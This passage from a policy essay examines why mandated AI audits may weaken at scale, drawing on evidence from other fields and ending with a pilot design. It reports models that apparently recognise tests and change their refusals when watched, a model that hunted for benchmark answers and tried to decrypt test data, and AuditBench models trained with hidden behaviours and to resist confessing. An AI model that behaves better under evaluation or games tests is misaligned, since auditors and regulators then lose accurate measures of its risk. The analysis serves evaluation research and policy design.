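Some individuals' names had much larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, lowered the model's confidence in its own predicted behaviour by 5 points and made it 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The name of the linguist Emily Bender made it 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious. The largest of 280 effects is usually partly due to chance, but Zhong and colleagues then tested Askell's name on 24 models from six families. It lowered the confidence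 of 22 of them, and 16 of those changes were statistically significant. The names with the largest effects may still differ between models, as Askell ranked only 45th when the researchers repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal these changes. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30 per cent of its reasoning and an older GLM model in 64 per cent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3 per cent of the time, though their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent. An auditor who searched most recent models' reasoning for such remarks would find almost none and might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

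The study did not compare tests with real use and included no group of government evaluators, so it cannot show how a model would respond to an auditor. It does suggest that evaluators could, as an inexpensive precaution, run some of their tests from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers and check whether the results differ.

### Would standard tests be easier to recognise?

A mandate will probably lead to more standardised tests, because regulators want to compare companies and auditors want to save time. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers to use "standardised protocols and tools". If evaluators use the same questions year after year, models may recognise them more often. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured whether models recognise a test more often once it becomes routine.

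Several findings make it plausible that models recognise tests and behave differently in them. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. *Comparative analysis of black box methods* suggests that style and content may reveal that a prompt is a test, since ordinary users rarely send multiple-choice questions about biological weapons. In an experiment with 32,000 runs on six models, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* found that changes in refusals were more closely related to whether a prompt looked like a test than to what the models wrote in their reasoning.

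When a test is reused, its questions and descriptions spread online and into training data, so a model might recognise that particular test and not just the general style. In one similar case, Claude Opus 4.6 searched online for the answers to BrowseComp, a public benchmark, and tried to decrypt the test's data instead of solving the problems.

The effect on a score could be large. Let a be the share of harmful requests a model grants in ordinary use, b the share it grants when it recognises a test, and r the share of test questions it recognises. The evaluator will observe

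r × b + (1 − r) × a

Suppose the model grants 20 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use and 5 per cent when it recognises a test. If it recognises a tenth of the questions in a new test, the evaluator will find that it grants 18.5 per cent of harmful requests. If it recognises four-fifths of them after the test becomes standard, the measured rate will fall to 8 per cent. That is a drop of more than half, although the model still grants 20 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use.

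Standardisation may not matter this much. If models mainly detect that a situation is artificial, they would recognise a new test written in the same style as easily as a standard one. A standard test can also use realistic material, such as real customers' requests with the personal details removed. With years of results, evaluators would have a better chance of noticing a sudden improvement that does not show up in ordinary use.

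Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether reusing questions leads models to recognise them and behave better on them. They could write 400 questions of equal difficulty, publish half for developers to use for a year, and keep the rest secret. If new models then recognised the published questions more often than the secret ones, and also behaved better on them, reuse would be a likely cause. Models trained before the questions came out should show no such difference. The researchers would need to look for recognition inside the models as well as in their written reasoning, which requires access that only open models or cooperative developers provide.

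Test recognition does much less damage to a test like Zero Energy. A model can't break into a network by realising that the network is a simulation, so success proves it has the ability. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test might have held back. Regulators can therefore rely more on a result that shows a danger than on one that shows none, but a developer seeking to release a model will usually be relying on the latter. The Decoder reports that Needham and colleagues want evaluators to measure test recognition as a separate result. An audit report could do this by giving each result that shows no danger alongside an estimate of how often the model recognised the test.

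## Which features of an evaluation method predict decline

Eight features plausibly make an evaluation method worse when more depends on the result: models can recognise the tests, test items are public or reused, the auditee decides whether the rules apply to it, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, the work needs scarce skill, the method leaves much to judgement, nobody repeats a sample of the work, and no later outcome would reveal an error.

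| Case | Features present | Outcome | Evidence for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract teachers in Kenya | Much judgement (school committees assessed the teachers) | Scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations under a charity and 0.02 under the ministry | Randomised experiment |
| Home energy reports | Utilities decided whether to join | Later sites saved 1.26 per cent; forecasts were 1.66 and 1.92 | Randomised trials at 111 sites |
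| Smaller classes in California | Scarce skill | Most of the benefit survived | Comparison of grades within schools |
| Surgical checklists and school assessments | Hospital staff checked their own work; nobody repeated the checks across Ontario | Deaths nearly halved in the pilot and hardly changed in Ontario; assessed schools did not improve | Before-and-after studies for checklists; randomised experiment for schools |
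| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Auditee chose and paid the auditor; no regular repeat checks | Reform cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent | Randomised experiment |
| Bias audits in New York | Auditee decides coverage and pays; much judgement; no routine repeat checks; no later outcome | Students found audits from 18 of 391 employers | Searches of websites and reports |
| Chatbot Arena | Developers choose which versions to publish; some questions recur | Choosing the best score inflates it; lost accuracy unmeasured | Simulations and small experiments |
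| Red-teaming exercises | Scarce skill; much judgement | Results varied between teams; share of flaws found unknown | Descriptions of exercises |
| Tests of frontier models | Developer controls access; scarce skill; much judgement; recognisable tests | Voluntary tests found dangerous abilities; no compulsory audit published yet | Individual trials |

Nine cases are too few to estimate a separate weight for each of the eight features, especially as several features usually occur together. In some cases nobody measured a decline. But the evidence for some features is clearly better than for others.

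### Control over the audit

The best evidence concerns two features, auditees paying their auditors and nobody repeating the audits. Gujarat's experiment changed both, along with the fees, so it is stronger evidence for the combined changes than for any one of them. Aircraft certification provides observational evidence from a more extreme case, in which the manufacturer's own employees did much of the checking. Brundage and colleagues recount that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

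The pymetrics audit is a counterexample, since pymetrics paid for it and the auditors still reported a gap in the company's safeguards. However, the auditors were university researchers who presumably did not depend on selling the company another audit.

Repeat checks can also catch honest mistakes. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) re-examined their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which had checked whether results held when they altered the tests. They found five kinds of technical fault that could produce a conclusion without showing in the published numbers. After they applied six checks, none of their results counted as confirmed. The study was small and covered only two models, but it shows why a second evaluator should rerun some of the tests instead of only reading the report. Repeat checks probably matter less when little depends on the result. School ratings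 in Madhya Pradesh were informative, perhaps because nobody gained from falsifying them.

The evidence on letting auditees decide whether they are covered is observational. New York's employers had good reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, and few published audits. Home energy reports support the same point by analogy, since the utilities that joined early were unusual. Similarly, Allcott found that American hospitals that had hosted clinical trials were larger, had more advanced technology and had lower death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia, but also had more hospital-acquired conditions.

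What an auditee gains or loses by staying out may matter as much as who decides whether it takes part. California let schools choose whether to join but offered them money, and more than 90 per cent joined. Gujarat required factories to file audits, but about 30 per cent failed to do so in a given year.

### Skill and judgement

The idea that a shortage of skilled staff predicts decline has less support than debates about AI auditing might suggest. Observational evidence from California indicates that novice teachers reduced the benefit of smaller classes, but only modestly. Results also fell short in Kenya, even though trained teachers were waiting for jobs, and in Ontario, even though the checklist needed almost no new staff.

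AI could still be different. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in frontier AI evaluation had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. They thought people from related fields could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of simpler systems. Small teams with modest budgets found serious problems in every system they examined in the Global South, including bias that remained after developers had removed variables such as race or sex. The auditors say their work is cheap because they have done several hundred audits and assessments over a decade. New firms would not have that experience when a mandate begins. The auditors were also describing their own work, and nobody had planted flaws to test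 what they missed.

The evidence on methods that rely on judgement is observational. Evaluators disagreed about risk in the NIST pilot, and graders at DEF CON disagreed about what counted as a failure. The Center for Democracy and Technology says there is little agreement about the main risks of AI or how they might arise. Judgement makes a bad audit harder to prove, but audits that don't need it can still be dishonest. Gujarat's auditors only had to measure pollution, and many still filed false numbers. Kenya's largest gains came where school committees had training in supervising well-paid teachers.

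### Test items, recognition and later outcomes

Experiments with Arena data and school arithmetic show that familiar questions can raise a model's score. But the leading models' scores fell little or not at all on new arithmetic problems, so reusing questions does not make every score unreliable. These studies did not test the effect of legally requiring the questions to be used.

Experiments also support the worry that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. But these models do not always behave better, and recognition can't explain a successful break-in at Zero Energy. The claim that compulsory tests become easier to recognise is still an inference.

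The case for measuring later outcomes rests on analogy with other fields. Deaths in Ontario and test scores in Madhya Pradesh revealed problems that completed forms had hidden. But Madhya Pradesh expanded its programme anyway, so measuring outcomes helps only if officials act on the results. Outcomes are also hard to track for AI. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that testing before release is not enough and that audits must continue while people use a system. It also warns that large audits will need software to pick out the relevant data, which adds another source of error.

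### The likeliest failure of each method

Compulsory bias audits are most likely to fail through omission. Employers can leave themselves out, and auditors can leave out applicants or inconvenient figures. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes cases in which the published rate and a second figure, which the auditor had already calculated, supported opposite conclusions. It proposes nine disclosures, none of which requires institutions to collect new demographic data. Disclosure would not fix a poor measure, though. Filippi and colleagues found that New York's measures for scored candidates could also fail on data from a real recruitment application.

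Benchmark scores are likely to rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure, because developers can train on similar questions, choose favourable test conditions or publish the best of several results.

Expert red-teaming is most likely to fail by producing a report that finds no problems after a short or unskilled search. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators of frontier models rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. The worst behavior they find is only a lower bound on how badly the system can behave.

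Automated red-teaming will probably keep finding familiar flaws and miss unfamiliar ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied prompts.

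The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that learned from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models also received the stronger training against confessing. Some tools produced useful clues on their own but did not help the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which failed to use the clues or drew the wrong conclusion from them. That model is relatively small, so newer ones may do better. But a pilot that used only one kind of planted flaw could still give a very misleading detection rate.

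An organisation-wide audit, which examines a company's staff, records and decisions as well as its models, is most likely to become an exercise in producing documents. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) warns that auditors and auditees may both benefit from the appearance of rigour. If the company chooses the auditor and nobody repeats the audit, both can be satisfied with a report confirming that every policy exists. It is harder and more expensive to find out whether anyone follows the policies.

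### Standard tests and expert judgement

A standard test takes less skill to run, gives comparable results and is easy to repeat, but it is easier to game because developers know what to expect. Developers cannot prepare as easily for expert evaluators, who can change their approach when something looks odd. However, there are few good evaluators, and outsiders find their conclusions harder to check.

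Suppose a standard test finds 70 per cent of flaws in its first year but only 40 per cent by its third, because developers have learned to pass it. The best experts find 80 per cent throughout, and the ordinary experts that most companies can hire find 50 per cent. The test finds more flaws than ordinary experts at first, but fewer two years later.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that an evaluation is necessary only if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome. A regulator that applied this rule to the first-year results would drop the ordinary experts just before the standard test got worse. Regulators should instead compare how well they expect the methods to perform over the whole period of legal use. The article also warns that a single measure of effectiveness would be inadequate because evaluations provide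 several kinds of information.

Using both methods may be better than choosing one. If the standard test finds 40 per cent of flaws and ordinary experts find half of those it misses, together they find 70 per cent. They would find fewer if both tended to miss the same flaws. The standard test could also draw its questions at random from a large secret collection, which would slow gaming without requiring more experts.

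### From 90 per cent to 36 per cent

Several modest weaknesses can add up to a large decline. Imagine a pilot that covers every system in a small group and detects 90 per cent of the flawed ones. Under a mandate, companies submit only 70 per cent of flawed systems, auditors detect 60 per cent of those, and they truthfully report 85 per cent of what they detect. The share of flawed systems that comes to light is

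0.70 × 0.60 × 0.85 = 0.357

or about 36 per cent. Out of 100 flawed systems, companies submit 70, auditors detect 42 and the regulator hears about 36. Another 34 go through the audit and come out with a clean report, which may be worse than no report if customers rely on it.

| Improvement | Flawed systems that come to light, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Auditors report every detection truthfully | 42 |
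| Companies submit every flawed system | 51 |
| Auditors detect 90 per cent, as in the pilot | 54 |
| Companies submit every system and auditors report truthfully | 60 |

Restoring the pilot's detection rate would help more than any other single change. A ten-point improvement in the rate at one stage would also help most at detection, because it is the weakest of the three stages. But better detection may require skilled people and more time. A regulator might find it cheaper to name the companies covered and to assign and back-check their auditors. If both measures worked perfectly, together they would reveal more flawed systems than better detection would, even if auditors still missed 40 per cent of them.

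The three rates may not be independent. If the 30 missing systems belong to secretive companies, auditors might detect only 40 per cent of their flaws. Full submission would then reveal 46 flawed systems instead of 51. But back-checks could improve two rates at once, because an auditor who expects a second team to repeat the work has reason to search carefully and report honestly.

### Why a mandate might improve evaluation

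A mandatory scheme that detects 36 per cent of flawed systems can still find more of them than a voluntary scheme that detects 90 per cent of the flawed systems it tests. To match the mandatory scheme, the voluntary one would have to test 40 per cent of all flawed systems. Makers and users of hiring software probably volunteer far too rarely for that. The comparison is closer among frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic already work regularly with outside evaluators, although Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI had been less consistent.

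Mandates can also improve audits by compelling developers to give evaluators more access. Voluntary evaluators of frontier models have rarely, if ever, seen training data or a model's internal workings. Some have faced strict query limits, or had developers change the model halfway through a test. A law could guarantee evaluators enough time and computing power, and a stable version of the model. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. A company that had volunteered for an audit might cancel it to avoid that treatment.

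A mandate also creates steady demand, which gives firms a reason to train auditors and develop better tests, and even a small levy on the industry could pay for a lot of evaluation. The history of product testing partly supports this. Independent laboratories grew partly because of legal requirements, and according to Brundage and colleagues, mandates were often necessary to get every company to take part. New firms still appear each year to test for unusual risks. However, laboratories for electrical goods and toys had decades to develop their methods, while Illinois expects its first frontier audits in 2028.

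Demand can also attract bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a rule covering more companies might encourage auditors to produce a lot of poor work, and that small start-ups might abandon products because they can't afford an audit. Audit quality therefore depends on whether the law funds good work and checks it, as well as requiring reports.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that compulsion can help. The law already required the factories to be audited, so the regulator and researchers could assign them auditors they had not chosen. If participation had been voluntary, the factories with the most to hide could have refused to take part.

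### A pilot that measures the decline in advance

List (2026) argues that governments should start with the conditions a full programme will face and work backwards to its design. VoxDev's *Ideas getting bigger and better* recommends including List's "Option C" in the original study rather than a later one. For AI audits, that means measuring submission, detection and truthful reporting separately before the mandate takes full effect.

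The regulator would choose, for example, 60 companies at random from all those the law might cover and require them to take part in the pilot. Each company would state whether it thought the law applied to its system, but the pilot would test the system either way. The regulator could then count the flawed systems that would have escaped testing through claims of exemption.

Each system would get two separate audits, one by the method's designers and one by an ordinary audit firm. The regulator would assign the firms at random and limit them to the access and deadlines in the proposed law.

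The pilot would pay half of the ordinary firms the expected market fee and the other half enough to do the work thoroughly. Factories in Gujarat paid auditors less than a proper audit cost, so a pilot with only generous fees would miss an important cause of failure. A higher fee may do little without checks. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when officials faced a reasonably high chance of an audit. The pilot should therefore also vary whether the firms expect back-checks.

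Before the audits, a separate technical group would plant two flaws in a copy of each system, so that no customer used the faulty version. Economic theory supports this approach. Duflo and colleagues describe Rahman's proposal that an employer secretly change something and check whether the monitor reports it. Given the AuditBench results, the group should vary the types of flaws and how it creates them. For an organisation-wide audit, the group could remove a safety approval from a copy of the company's records.

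With 120 planted flaws, a measured detection rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is small enough to show a fall from 90 to 60 per cent, but not a fall of five points. The margin would be wider if flaws in the same system tended to be found or missed together. The teams would also record false alarms.

Auditors would give their raw logs to the researchers in confidence. If a flaw appeared in the logs but not in the report, the auditor probably found it and chose not to report it. If it appeared in neither, a back-check team would repeat a random fifth of the tests to check whether the auditor had run them properly. To make the pressure realistic, the auditors and companies would know that the regulator would act on reports of real flaws.

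This design would need changes for frontier developers, because there are too few to sample 60. The regulator could include all of them and rely on the comparison between two teams testing the same model. It might also have to repeat the exercise with each new model to collect enough results.

The government should decide beforehand what result would delay the mandate. For instance, it might require ordinary auditors to detect and report at least half of the planted flaws before extending the mandate to more companies. Neither Kenya nor Madhya Pradesh made expansion depend on the results of its trial, so a promise to consider the evidence later may not be enough.

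Even a good pilot will miss problems that develop slowly, such as developers learning the test, and problems that appear only when every company hires an auditor at once. The regulator could keep planting flaws in a few randomly chosen audits every year after the mandate begins. If ordinary auditors found 60 per cent of the planted flaws in the first year and 40 per cent of equally hard-to-find ones in the third, the regulator would know that the audits were getting worse, even if every company filed its report on time.
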